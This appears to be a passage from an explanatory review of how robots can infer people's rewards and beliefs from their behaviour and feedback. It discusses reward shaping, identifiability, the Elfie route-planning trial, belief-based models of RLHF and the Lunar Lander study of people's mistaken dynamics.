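The walker who thinks the edge path carries a 10% chance of a fall takes 4 steps along it, has no dislike of the edge, and assigns a reward of −100 to falling. If shaping gives the foot of the cliff a potential of −100 and every other place a potential of 0, with γ = 1, the reward for the edge path becomes −4 + 0.1 × (−100) = −14. The reward for falling becomes −100 + 100 = 0. Shaping has turned a walker who fears a fall into one who wouldn't mind falling but dislikes the edge by 10 points.

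As long as the chance of a fall is 10%, the two rewards agree about the edge path. At any other chance they part:

| Chance of a fall | Value of the edge path, original reward | Value of the edge path, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −14 | −14 |
| 0% | −4 | −14 |
| 50% | −54 | −14 |

A robot that knows the ground is stable will take the edge path under the original reward and the 8-step inland route under the shaped one. The shaped reward can also make the robot reckless. At a crumbling cliff where half of all walkers fall and the detour takes 20 steps, the detour scores 34 points higher than the edge path under the original reward but 6 points lower under the shaped one.

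The problem arises when the shaping term is averaged over possible outcomes. Ng and colleagues attached the potential to each individual transition, so a walker would lose 100 points on reaching the foot of the cliff and regain them on leaving. Shaping in that form leaves the best policy unchanged under all dynamics, because the robot recalculates the expected loss whenever the chance of a fall changes. But a reward r(s, a) that depends only on state and action has the person's 10% chance of a fall built into the −14, and the robot can't remove it without knowing that it is there.

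The ambiguity is therefore harmless if the robot only has to predict or copy a person in an unchanging environment. It becomes a problem when the robot plans with dynamics that differ from the ones the person had in mind, which happens from the start if the person has a false belief about how the environment works. Even so, Rawat and Rust cite work showing that certain forecasts of behaviour in new conditions are the same for every reward that fits the old data.

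### Would the simplest explanation do?

The walker who fears a fall and the walker who values each inland step for its own sake don't seem equally plausible. When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, and a robot might do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity isn't enough once the robot stops assuming it knows how people choose.

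Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. The robot sees the policy and has to recover both parts. Without further assumptions, any reward fits the policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy. They add a result by Everitt and colleagues that if the robot can't tell which reward is right, then whatever it does, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

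One could also prefer simpler pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann define by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Some absurd pairs are very short by this measure. In one, the walker wants nothing and the planner just reproduces their habits. In another, they get one point for each habitual action and always take the action that earns the most points immediately. In a third, they lose a point for each habitual action and always pick the worst option. Each of these pairs needs little more than a description of the policy, and no pair can be much shorter than that, because any pair can be used to compute the policy.

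Flipping the signs also works on a sensible pair, such as the walker who fears a fall and plans well. The flipped version wants to fall but plans so badly that they nearly always choose the route where a fall can't happen. The two behave identically in every situation, and the program for the second is only a few symbols longer than the program for the first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the pair a reasonable observer would choose is considerably longer than the absurd ones. One reason is that human biases are complicated. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account would have to state how much of each price was a mistake. Another is that people disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they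 hear the opposing argument.

There are two objections to this part of the argument. If brains do work by combining something like goals with something like planning, a reasonable pair could be long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, since they need the policy first. The argument also seems too broad, because it would apply equally to physics. One could split the history of the universe just as absurdly into an empty starting condition and a law that lists every event, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

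Those objections weaken the claim about length, but they don't rule out the mirror image. If its program is 5 bits longer and the robot halves its confidence for each extra bit, the robot gives the mirror image a chance of 1 in 33, or about 3%. Observing more behaviour can't lower that figure, because both pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation. The remaining doubt matters for a robot that is trying to help someone, because the two pairs imply opposite conclusions about what would count as help.

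Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that preferring explanations that are quick to compute as well as short doesn't help the robot either. The idea behind this preference is that brains have limited time. But the planner-reward pair with no reward runs as fast as the policy, and the other absurd pairs can be made to run nearly as fast if the planner can read the program that defines the reward.

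Looking inside the person's head is more promising, and their own example shows what it could add. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one of his 990 possible hands can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his manner, that he will. Her call fits both explanations, even though they give her opposite goals and opposite beliefs about who is ahead. Reading her decision procedure to see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner would settle the question, but only if one knew which part of the procedure represented the cards and which represented his manner, and that is hard to know in a brain.

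People could settle the question as they do in everyday life, by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, but only if they assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption and argue that no amount of behaviour can establish it. The noisily rational formula is one such assumption. It excludes the mirror image, since it never makes the worse option more likely to be chosen, but it doesn't help separate p from d in 100p + d = 10.

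### What else one could assume

The most common further assumption is that people's beliefs are correct. Economists call this rational expectations, and it corresponds to the matched-dynamics assumption in reward learning. The robot can then estimate the dynamics from what actually happens and treat them as the person's beliefs, which removes 360 of the 401 unknowns. But because the assumption rules out false beliefs, a robot that relies on it cannot find out whether a person's belief is false.

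Even then, 10 of the 40 rewards remain free. If the robot already knows the reward for one action in each state, called the anchor action, it has only 30 rewards to find from 30 numbers, and the solution is unique. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serialised fiction, in which the anchor was the option to stop. A reader who stops gets nothing more from the story, so the researchers could set that reward to 0.

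An incorrect anchor is hard to notice because the estimated rewards still fit the behaviour perfectly. Anchors also don't reveal beliefs. The cliff example already has two anchors, −8 for the inland route and −100 for a fall. They imply that the edge path has a reward of −14 + 100p, which is −14 if the robot thinks the walker knows the ground is stable and −4 if it thinks they expect a 10% chance of falling.

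One can also assume that the reward is known and work out the belief. If d is 0, then p must be 10%. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, did this with professional tennis players, assuming that a server wants only to win the game they are serving. They used point-by-point records of whether each serve went to the receiver's left, right or body. For ten pairings of top men, they estimated how likely each kind of serve actually was to land in and win the point. They also estimated what a server would have to believe about those chances for his choices to make sense.

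The two often differed. By their estimate, Nadal won 71% of his service games against Djokovic and could have won 91.5% by choosing better serve directions, at least until Djokovic noticed the change. They attributed such losses mainly to false beliefs rather than to an inability to plan.

How false a player's inferred beliefs look depends on how far ahead we assume he plans. If Murray was planning to the end of the game, his serves to Djokovic made sense only if he believed he had a 58% chance of winning it, whereas he won 72% of those games. If he was planning only for the current point, the beliefs that fit his serves also imply a 72% chance, so most of the apparent pessimism disappears. Anderson and colleagues compared three degrees of foresight and found that the most far-sighted version fitted best for only one of the ten pairings. In two pairings, a flexible description that assumed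 no aims fitted better than all three.

Knowing the reward isn't enough either, since the example with 10 states still leaves 360 beliefs to estimate from 30 numbers. Anderson and colleagues reduced the beliefs to 32 parameters by assuming that the chances vary regularly with the score and recent serves. They also required the beliefs to fit the results of the serves as well as their directions, which keeps the estimates from straying too far from the truth.

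In *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, Dupuy (2026) used the same collection of matches but made the opposite assumption, that players maximise perfectly. Dupuy studied a different decision, how much risk to take on a serve. A safer serve lands in more often but is easier to return. Many players serve more safely than they should if they only want to win points, and Dupuy infers that they enjoy winning rallies. The estimated taste for rallies was positive for 119 of 151 players, and significantly so for 76. Without it, a player's chance of winning a match would rise by 2.4 percentage points, and expected prize money at the 2025 US Open by about $33,000.

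A false belief would explain the same serves. In Dupuy's model, the player maximises the chance of winning the point with the serve alone plus b times the chance of winning it in a rally, where b is the weight on rally wins. A player who cares only about winning but thinks they win rallies b times as often as they do would maximise the same expression. If b = 1.1, an observer can't tell from the serves whether the player values a rally win 10% more than a win on the serve or thinks they win rallies 10% more often than they do.

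Dupuy also offers evidence from outside the serves. Players often talk about enjoying the game, and top players spend about 90% of their practice on rallies from the baseline, although servers win roughly 45% of their points on serves that aren't returned. The talk of enjoyment slightly supports the preference explanation, but a mistaken belief about what wins points would explain the practice about as well as a love of rallies. Since direction and risk are separate choices, both studies could be right, but each study's assumption determined in advance whether the explanation would be a belief or a preference.

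### Putting up a fence

The remaining option is to change the person's situation and watch again. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to recover the reward, up to an added constant, if the person has the same reward in both and the environments differ sufficiently. Their condition involves two functions of the state, w and w̃. Let p and γ describe the first environment, and p̃ and γ̃ the second. The environments differ sufficiently if the equation

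w(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ p̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition through shaping. Each side of the equation is the amount that a shaping takes off the reward in one environment. If two shapings take off the same amount everywhere, the shaped reward fits both sets of behaviour as well as the true one does, and nobody can tell them apart. With 10 states and 4 actions, w and w̃ have 20 values between them and must satisfy 40 equations, so such coincidences are rare unless the environments are very alike.

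In the cliff example, the second environment could be the same path with a sturdy fence along the edge. Suppose the walker sees the fence and accepts that nobody can fall. This removes the term for falling, so the log odds of going inland change from 100p + d − 4 to d − 4. The difference is 100p, the quantity the robot was trying to infer.

| Walker | Goes inland, no fence | Goes inland, fence |
|---|---|---|
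| Expects a fall (p = 10%, d = 0) | 99.75% | 1.8% |
| Some of each (p = 5%, d = 5) | 99.75% | 73.1% |
| Dislikes the edge (p = 0, d = 10) | 99.75% | 99.75% |

The fence doesn't change the real dynamics, because the ground was stable and nobody would have fallen without it. It changes the walker's behaviour only by changing what the walker believes. A robot that assumed the walker's beliefs were correct would treat the situations with and without the fence as identical, so it couldn't explain why the walker suddenly switched to the short route.

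One fence doesn't meet Cao and colleagues' full condition because it changes only one action in one place. The robot could still add 3 points to both routes and subtract 3 from whatever follows them, and the result would fit both sets of trips. This doesn't matter when the only question is which route to take. Two other gaps matter more. First, the robot learns 100p only because it assumes the reward for a fall is −100. If that number is also unknown, the robot can learn only the product of p and the loss, so a 10% chance of losing 100 points looks the same as a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Second, the fence can't separate a walker who stays inland for the sake of the birds nesting along the cliff from one who can't stand heights. Both reasons go into d, although in the first case the robot's own reward function needs correcting.

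The method fails if the walker's beliefs don't change. Perhaps they don't notice the fence, or they think the posts are rotten. They still put the chance of a fall at 10% and still go inland on 99.75% of trips. The person's dynamics are then the same in both environments, so the equation above holds whenever w and w̃ are equal, and the second set of trips adds no information. But the robot assumes the fence has removed the fear, so it infers from the unchanged behaviour that the walker dislikes the edge by 10 points, and becomes more confident in this wrong answer than it was before the fence was built.

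If the walker only partly doubts the fence, the robot makes a smaller error. For example, if the fence lowers the walker's estimate of the chance of a fall from 10% to 6%, they will go inland on 88% of trips. The robot will infer a 4% chance of a fall and a dislike of 6 points, even though the walker has no dislike.

The theorem also assumes perfect knowledge of the policy, which takes many observations to approach when habits are strong. A walker who goes inland 99.75% of the time takes the edge about once in 400 trips. After 100 trips the robot will probably have seen no exceptions, just as with a walker who has twice the aversion. Cao and colleagues warn that when the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policy can become large errors in the reward. Pooling people would supply more data, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse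 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the two environments as belonging to two experts. However, both experts must have the same reward, which is a strong assumption when the question is whether people's preferences differ.

Adding a fence may change even a single walker's reward. Someone who always knew the ground was stable but hated the sight of the open drop may feel much better behind the fence. They will then start taking the short route, just as a person with a false belief would, and the robot will wrongly infer that the fence corrected their belief. To change only what people believe, one would have to leave the cliff looking the same and tell them something new about the ground.

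## Do people judge a robot differently when only their beliefs change?

A fence changes how a cliff looks as well as how risky it seems. In 2026, Shaheen and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only what they told people about the ground. They randomly assigned 211 participants to read either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery. Everyone worked on the same maps with the same goal, so any large difference between the two groups' feedback must come from the text.

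### A journey that never starts

Participants helped plan a route for a character called Elfie, who had to cross a 6-by-12 grid with 12 to 25 holes to fetch a cookie. They never saw Elfie attempt a route. Watching a few safe crossings might have changed their beliefs and undone the effect of the text.

Participants first looked at pictures of two settings, one with dry grass and one with ice and snow. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one setting. Before reading anything about the ground, participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip when following each of two plans, one beside the cliff edge and one away from it, and drew their own route. These answers showed what they initially believed and how cautiously they planned.

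Participants next read one of two messages with new information, again assigned at random. One began "Relax: Stable Ground!" and described cliff edges as completely safe. The other began "BE CAREFUL!" and described extremely slippery tiles that sloped towards the cliffs. Both groups read that Elfie was always safe away from the edge. Participants then rated the two plans again. The researchers used the new rating of the plan beside the edge, from 1 (least likely to slip) to 5, to measure belief.

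Participants then played three games in random order, each with a practice map and five scored rounds. In the comparison game, they chose between a route suited to stable ground and one suited to slippery ground. In the correction game, they dragged points on a route the computer had planned. In the intervention game, which resembles using an off switch, they placed up to five obstacles. The computer kept the route up to each obstacle and replanned the rest. Three of the five starting routes in the correction and intervention games clashed with the pictures, to discourage participants from accepting every route.

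The researchers turned all three kinds of feedback into one score:

score = [ d(stable) + 125 − d(slippery) ] / 2

Here d(stable) is the average distance between a participant's routes and routes suited to stable ground, and d(slippery) is the same for slippery ground. The constant 125 is the distance between a straight path and one that hugs the edge of the map. A participant whose routes lie 40 from the stable ones and 100 from the slippery ones scores 32.5. If the distances are swapped, the score is 92.5. A high score means the participant plans as if the ground were slippery.

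### Following the effect through belief

The researchers used mediation analysis to find out whether the text worked by changing beliefs. This method splits the effect of a cause into an indirect effect, which passes through an intermediate variable called the mediator, and a direct effect, which is everything else (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024, *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*). In the Elfie trial, the cause is the text, the mediator is the danger rating and the outcome is the feedback score.

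The calculation needs three estimates. The first, usually written a, is how much the text changes the danger rating. The second, b, is how much feedback varies with the rating among people who read the same text. The third is the direct effect, which is the difference in feedback between people who read different texts but gave the same rating. Multiplying a by b gives the indirect effect, and in a linear model the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

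Shaheen and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, adjusting for the answers participants gave before reading the text. Effects are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the safe text on perceived danger (a) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in feedback per SD of perceived danger (b) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
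| Indirect effect (a × b) | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |
| Total effect | −1.068 | −0.989 |
| Share passing through measured belief | 56% | 33% |

The negative signs mean that people who read the safe text saw less danger and gave feedback closer to the stable routes than people who read the danger text. The total effect is large, about one SD in both settings. Both intervals for the indirect effect exclude zero, which supports the idea that people judge routes partly by what they believe about the ground.

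The shares are imprecise. With the totals held fixed, the intervals allow a share anywhere from 27% to 86% on grass and from 15% to 55% on ice. The indirect effects in the two settings didn't differ significantly (the interval for the difference runs from −0.641 to 0.102), so there is little reason to think belief mattered more on grass.

The researchers also found no significant difference between comparisons, corrections and interventions. This test can miss modest differences, but it gives no sign that any of the three is unaffected by false beliefs. An engineer therefore can't expect to avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons. The order of the games had a small effect on ice, where feedback was 0.168 SD more cautious in the first game than in the third.

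### What else the text may have changed

Some of the direct effect may come from beliefs the danger rating missed, because a single five-point question about one plan is a crude measure of what someone thinks about a whole landscape. Schuler and colleagues give an example in which a mediator has a reliability of 0.80, a level researchers often accept. The indirect effect comes out about 20% too small, and the missing amount is counted in the direct effect instead. By that rule, poor measurement alone could explain the whole direct effect if the rating had a reliability of about 0.56 on grass or 0.33 on ice. A reliability of 0.56 is believable for one question, but 0.33 would be very poor, so something else probably contributed to the direct effect on ice.

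The indirect effect could also be too large because the researchers randomised the text but couldn't randomise what each person believed after reading it. Someone who hates edges may both rate a slip as more likely and choose wider detours. The analysis would then count a preference as an effect of belief. Using the ratings and routes from before the text should remove some of this bias, but perhaps not all. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* describes a trial called SARAH in which a moderate amount of such hidden influence would reduce the estimated indirect effect to zero. Shaheen and colleagues don't report a similar check. The total effect doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the text.

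Participants may also have gone along with what they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground instead of telling people which route to choose, but they still used the commands "BE CAREFUL!" and "Relax". *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, which reviewed 52 studies, found that cues about a study's hypothesis shift answers towards it by 0.21 SD on average. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, told some of their 2,252 participants what they expected to find. This changed what people thought the hypothesis was but had no detectable effect on what they did, and the team concluded that any effect was probably below 0.20 SD.

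The direct effects in the Elfie trial are two to three times as large as that, so ordinary compliance probably can't explain all of them. But Woodley and colleagues tested experienced online participants, and note that earlier studies found compliance most consistently in small, in-person samples of students. They also cite economic games in which researchers asked people outright to act a certain way as a favour, which shifted behaviour by 0.23 to 1.06 SD. If Elfie's planners took "BE CAREFUL!" as that kind of request, compliance could explain much more of the effects.

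It is also hard to tell belief from compliance in an invented world. There is no real ice under Elfie, so a participant who rates a slip as very likely may only have accepted the premise of the game. A driver who thinks the road is icy believes it in a stronger sense, and might hold the belief more stubbornly or act on it more consistently. If compliance affects the danger rating as well as the routes, the indirect effect would also include some of its influence.

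Finally, the text may have changed how much people minded a fall. The game's goal stayed the same, but an urgent warning could make falling into a hole seem worse as well as more likely. That would be a change in preference, and much of it would show up in the direct effect. Shaheen and colleagues also raise the possibility that planning on dangerous ground is mentally harder, which they say they didn't explore.

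### From two groups to one person

Nearly all the participants (97.2%) had ties to Arizona State University, and their average age was 20. The texts also described the ground as either completely safe or extremely slippery, and few people outside an experiment learn anything so extreme. A walker who is wrong by only a few percentage points might behave much more like one who is right.

The trial also didn't let people see how things turned out, which normally corrects a false belief. A person might relax after watching a robot walk the edge a few times. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that this always works, because a cautious person may stop the robot before it reaches the edge, and people often hold on to beliefs about risk despite contrary evidence.

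Even a large difference between groups is weak evidence about any one person. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and a robot knows both averages. If it guessed from one participant's score which text that person had read, it would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Guessing would be harder in someone's home, where the robot couldn't assume that the person held one of exactly two beliefs and would also have to consider that the person might dislike edges.

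### Doubting the driver instead of the road

People can also hold false beliefs about the robot, like the owner who doesn't know that a vacuum gets stuck on hardwood. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reported that the numerical feedback people give an agent during training depends on the agent's current policy, and suggested studying how the policy people believe the agent has differs from its actual one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training an agent on people's choices between pairs of examples. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues ask whether those choices depend on what people think the agent will be capable of.

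Their opening example is a car that can drive straight to its destination along a cliff or take a longer road away from it. Nothing goes wrong in the clip of the cliff road, but a car trained to copy that clip may copy it badly, or may drive off the edge after the copied stretch ends. Someone who expects the car to be a mediocre driver has a good reason to prefer the longer road, even if they want to arrive quickly and know the cliff road is in perfect condition.

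Dandekar and colleagues assume that the person imagines some policy π for the trained agent. Q(s, a) and V(s) then have their usual meanings, except that the agent goes on to follow π instead of the best policy. The difference A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is called the advantage. It measures how much better the action is than what the imagined agent would typically do. In the belief-based model, the chance that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

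P(1 over 2) = exp(β Σ₁ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ)) / [ exp(β Σ₁ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ)) + exp(β Σ₂ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ add up the advantages over the steps of each clip. This is the noisily rational formula with advantages under the imagined policy in place of rewards. Other common models of comparisons use the reward collected within the clip, or assume that the agent will act perfectly from then on.

A small example shows why the imagined policy matters. An agent can take a safe action that earns 0 points, or a risky one that leads to a second choice, where one option wins 10 points and the other loses 10. The person comparing the actions sees only the first step, which earns no points either way. If they think the agent will pick the winning option 90% of the time, the risky action is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points to them, ignoring discounting, and they will almost certainly prefer it. If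 the trained agent picks the winning option only 30% of the time, it will lose 4 points on average by following their advice. Someone who expects 30% when the true figure is 90% will steer the agent towards the safe action, and it will miss out on 8 points on average.

Dandekar and colleagues treat the agent's own later choice as a risk from the person's point of view, because the person can influence only the action they are judging.

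### What a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief about an agent as the one that leads people to make the comparisons that train the best agent. If comparisons are unlimited and error-free and the agent can learn any policy, people should assume that it will act perfectly. If weak software or unreliable motors, for example, limit the agent, they should judge actions by the best policy it can achieve. Forming the ideal belief may require knowledge that nobody has before training.

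They also prove a limit on the damage from a wrong belief. Suppose a person's value for one action in one state differs from the ideal by δ. Then the trained agent's expected total reward falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

With a disagreement (δ) of 1 point and a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, the loss is at most 10 points. The proof assumes that each clip lasts one step, that the person makes no random errors and that the agent obeys every comparison. Under those conditions, the mistake changes the agent's action in only one state, and the agent loses at most δ on each visit to it. The discounted number of visits is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 10 here. An agent that spent 5% of its discounted time in that state would lose at most half a point.

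The proof needs a stricter measure of disagreement than the one the paper defines. The paper counts every belief that leads to the best trained agent as ideal, and defines δ as the distance to the nearest one. In the earlier example of the safe and risky actions, with a discount factor of 0.9, the risky action is worth 9 points if the trained agent would always pick the winning option. A person who thinks the agent has a 49% chance of winning values the risky action at −0.18 and prefers the safe one. Any estimate above 50% would have led to the right preference, so the disagreement is only about 0.18 and the formula limits the loss to 1.8 points, but the actual loss is 9 points.

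The bound does hold if δ is the distance from what the best trained agent would actually achieve, which is 9.18 in this case. Dandekar and colleagues extend the result to several mistakes by using the largest δ. This can also understate the loss, because a person who overrates one action by 1 point and underrates a better action in the same state by 1 point can miss a real gap of almost 2 points.

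To test less tidy conditions, they simulated an agent on a 7 by 7 grid. Each square had a reward of −1, except a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares worth −200. The agent acted at random on a fixed share of its steps. A simulated labeller compared 100 random journeys based on a belief about that share. The table gives the average return after training.

| Labeller's belief about the share of random steps | Actual 0% | Actual 10% | Actual 30% | Actual 50% |
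|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent that acted at random on 10% of its steps, which did better when the labeller assumed it was perfect. Underrating a perfect agent by assuming it acted at random on 30% of its steps lowered the return by 6.21, whereas assuming that the most erratic agent was perfect lowered it by only 1.09. Dandekar and colleagues nevertheless emphasise the danger of overrating an agent, which then learns to walk close to the cliffs and often falls. Larger errors weren't always worse. The most erratic agent did worse when the labeller assumed 10% randomness than when the labeller assumed none.

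### Fifteen pairs of driving clips

The simulated labeller was built to use the belief-based model, so Dandekar and colleagues also tested real people. They recruited participants online and randomly divided them into three groups. One group watched a simulated self-driving car obey the traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car. Another watched a car drift across lanes and crash. A control group saw no video. The researchers told participants that their answers would help improve a self-driving car, to get them to think about how the car might learn and not just about the clips.

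Each participant then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, both cars drove legally along the same path for the same length of time. One drove faster, in a way that could end badly for a car that copied it imperfectly, and the other drove more slowly, in a way that was more forgiving of mistakes.

People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.31, means that a randomly chosen person from the crash group would give more cautious answers than one from the good-driving group about two times in three, ignoring ties. On the bell-curve assumption, the same figure for the Elfie trial would be about four times in five. Neither video group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the crash and p = 0.847 for the good driving), so the study shows that the two videos led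 to different answers, but not which video had the larger effect.

The result also depends on a lot of filtering. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, which required them to strongly prefer good driving over a crash and over running a red light, and to be extremely confident in both answers. The researchers then randomly removed eight people to leave 46 in each group, although their main test doesn't need equal groups. They also kept only the answers given with extremely high confidence. All this filtering happened after people had watched the videos. If a video changed how sure people felt, the remaining groups may have differed in other ways too, which would undo some of the benefit of random assignment.

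To check that the videos had changed beliefs, the researchers asked the two groups that saw a video to comment on the car's driving, and had the language model GPT-4 rate the comments from 1 to 10. Comments from the group that saw the crash scored lower. But these participants had just watched the car crash, so this mostly confirms that they noticed, not that they expected the car to drive badly after training. The crash may also have made them think about accidents and value safety more in any car. Showing another group the same crash with a human at the wheel would have helped separate the two explanations.

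### Slippery ground or a clumsy robot?

The two studies suggest that a cautious choice can come from a belief about the world or a belief about the robot. The evidence for beliefs about the world is stronger, since the Elfie trial found a larger effect and measured the belief directly. It can be impossible to tell from the choice alone which belief led to it. For example, a perfect walker on ground where one step in three goes astray faces the same chances as a walker on solid ground who misplaces one step in three, so a person who believed either would prefer the same routes.

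Doubt about the robot and doubt about the ground lead to different judgments when the robot or the ground changes. If the robot gets better legs, a person who doubted the robot should accept the edge path, while a person who doubts the ground should still avoid it. At another cliff with firmer ground, only the person who doubted the ground should accept the edge path.

Feedback doesn't change whether the ground is slippery, but it does affect how skilled the robot becomes, so a low opinion of the robot's skill can be partly self-fulfilling. If people always steer a car away from narrow roads because they think it can't handle them, it may never get the practice that would prove them wrong.

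People can also be mistaken about what the robot has just done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite an experiment where a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The people judging it on video sometimes thought it had succeeded when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré propose treating such praise as a reward for what the person believes happened, which here would teach the robot to grasp the ball. Elfie's planners could see the whole route and the driving clips were meant to be easy to follow, so neither study tested this kind of mistake. Someone who knew everything about friction and the robot's abilities could still make it, and a second camera angle would correct it.

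## How can a robot estimate beliefs and reward together?

Shaheen and colleagues could separate the effect of belief because they chose what each group read. A robot in someone's home has to estimate what that one person believes and wants from how they act or rate the robot. Behaviour alone can't determine both, so each method has to assume something, and its estimate is only as accurate as that assumption.

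### When the reward is known

The problem is easiest when the robot already knows what the person is trying to achieve. Reddy and colleagues built a method for this case that searches for the dynamics under which the person's actions make the most sense. It assumes that the person is noisily rational, with β = 1, but plans with dynamics T that may differ from the real ones. The person works on several practice tasks, and the robot knows the reward Rᵢ for each task i. The values must then satisfy

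Qᵢ(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′) ]

where Vᵢ(s) is the logarithm of Σ exp(Qᵢ(s, a)) over the actions. Subject to this constraint, the method chooses T and the Qᵢ to minimise

− Σᵢ Σ log πᵢ(a | s)

where the inner sum runs over every action the person took in task i. This total is small when the person's actions are probable. Without the constraint, the robot could give a high Q to whatever the person did and learn nothing about T. Reddy and colleagues enforce it approximately, by adding a penalty that grows with the square of any mismatch between the two sides.

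One practice task isn't enough to show what a person believes the controls do. Suppose someone is steering a cart towards a target in the north and keeps pressing "left". They may think that "left" moves the cart north, but they would also press it if they thought it made the cart jump straight to the target. If they also press "left" for a second target in the north, the jump explanation fails, because one button can't reliably send the cart to two places.

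Another safeguard is to assume the person believes each action does what some action really does in that place. The person can then believe that "left" does what "up" does, but not that it teleports the cart. This assumption would allow the walker's fear of slipping, because a walker can step off a cliff, but it might rule out a fear that the whole cliff will collapse.

Reddy and colleagues first tried the method on simulated users in a 7-by-7 grid, where any of the 49 squares could be the target. Each user had the buttons mixed up, either in the same way everywhere or in different ways in different parts of the grid. The estimated beliefs became more accurate with more practice tasks, and a consistent mix-up was much easier to learn. Limiting the estimated beliefs to outcomes that can really happen helped when the mix-up was consistent but had mixed results when it varied. In another simulation,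 the user thought the arrow keys set a moving point's velocity when they really set its acceleration, so the point kept overshooting the target. The method correctly inferred that this user thought the point had no inertia.

Once the robot has learned someone's beliefs from tasks with known rewards, it can use those beliefs to learn the reward in a new task. In the simulations where users mixed up the buttons, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the reward when it assumed that the users knew the real dynamics, but succeeded when it used the beliefs the robot had learned.

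The robot's estimate of a person's beliefs depends on the practice rewards being right. If the robot leaves out a walker's 10-point dislike of the edge, it will conclude that the walker expects a 10% chance of falling. If the walker dislikes the edge on every practice errand, more errands won't expose the mistake, because each one will lead to the same wrong estimate and make the robot more confident in it.

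### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues tested whether real people act on false dynamics by having 12 participants play *Lunar Lander*. The player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags without crashing or flying off the screen. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a separate task. Each participant played 45 rounds alone and 45 with the computer's help, and the order varied between participants.

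The researchers drew 100 random settings of the game's physics and estimated which best explained how people played unaided. The best setting made the game slower than the real one. Players often crashed, seemingly because they underestimated gravity, and in a slower game the same actions would have been closer to optimal.

When a player fired a thruster, the computer worked out where the craft would go next in the slower version of the game, then took whichever action in the real game came closest to that result. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which wasn't a significant change.

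The study shows that the estimated dynamics are useful, but they may not describe what players believed. Someone who knows how fast the craft falls but can't react in time would also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that people who know the real dynamics may plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to compute. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would probably make the game easier for anyone. A third condition that slowed the craft without modelling beliefs would have shown how much of the improvement came from the lower speed.

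The study also does not show that the method can tell one person's beliefs from another's. The computer helped each participant using a model it had learned from previous participants. When the researchers later trained a model on each participant's own play, it matched the earlier model, so the method had found an error that the players shared.

### The same walk, opposite diagnoses

It was fairly safe to assume the players' reward in *Lunar Lander*, since even without help they rated their understanding of how to complete the task at 6.42 out of 7 on average. Reward coaching with RARE makes the reverse assumption. It assumes that the human and robot share the same model of the dynamics, and searches for a missing piece of the human's reward. If a player kept crashing, RARE would attribute the crashes to the player not knowing that crashing was bad.

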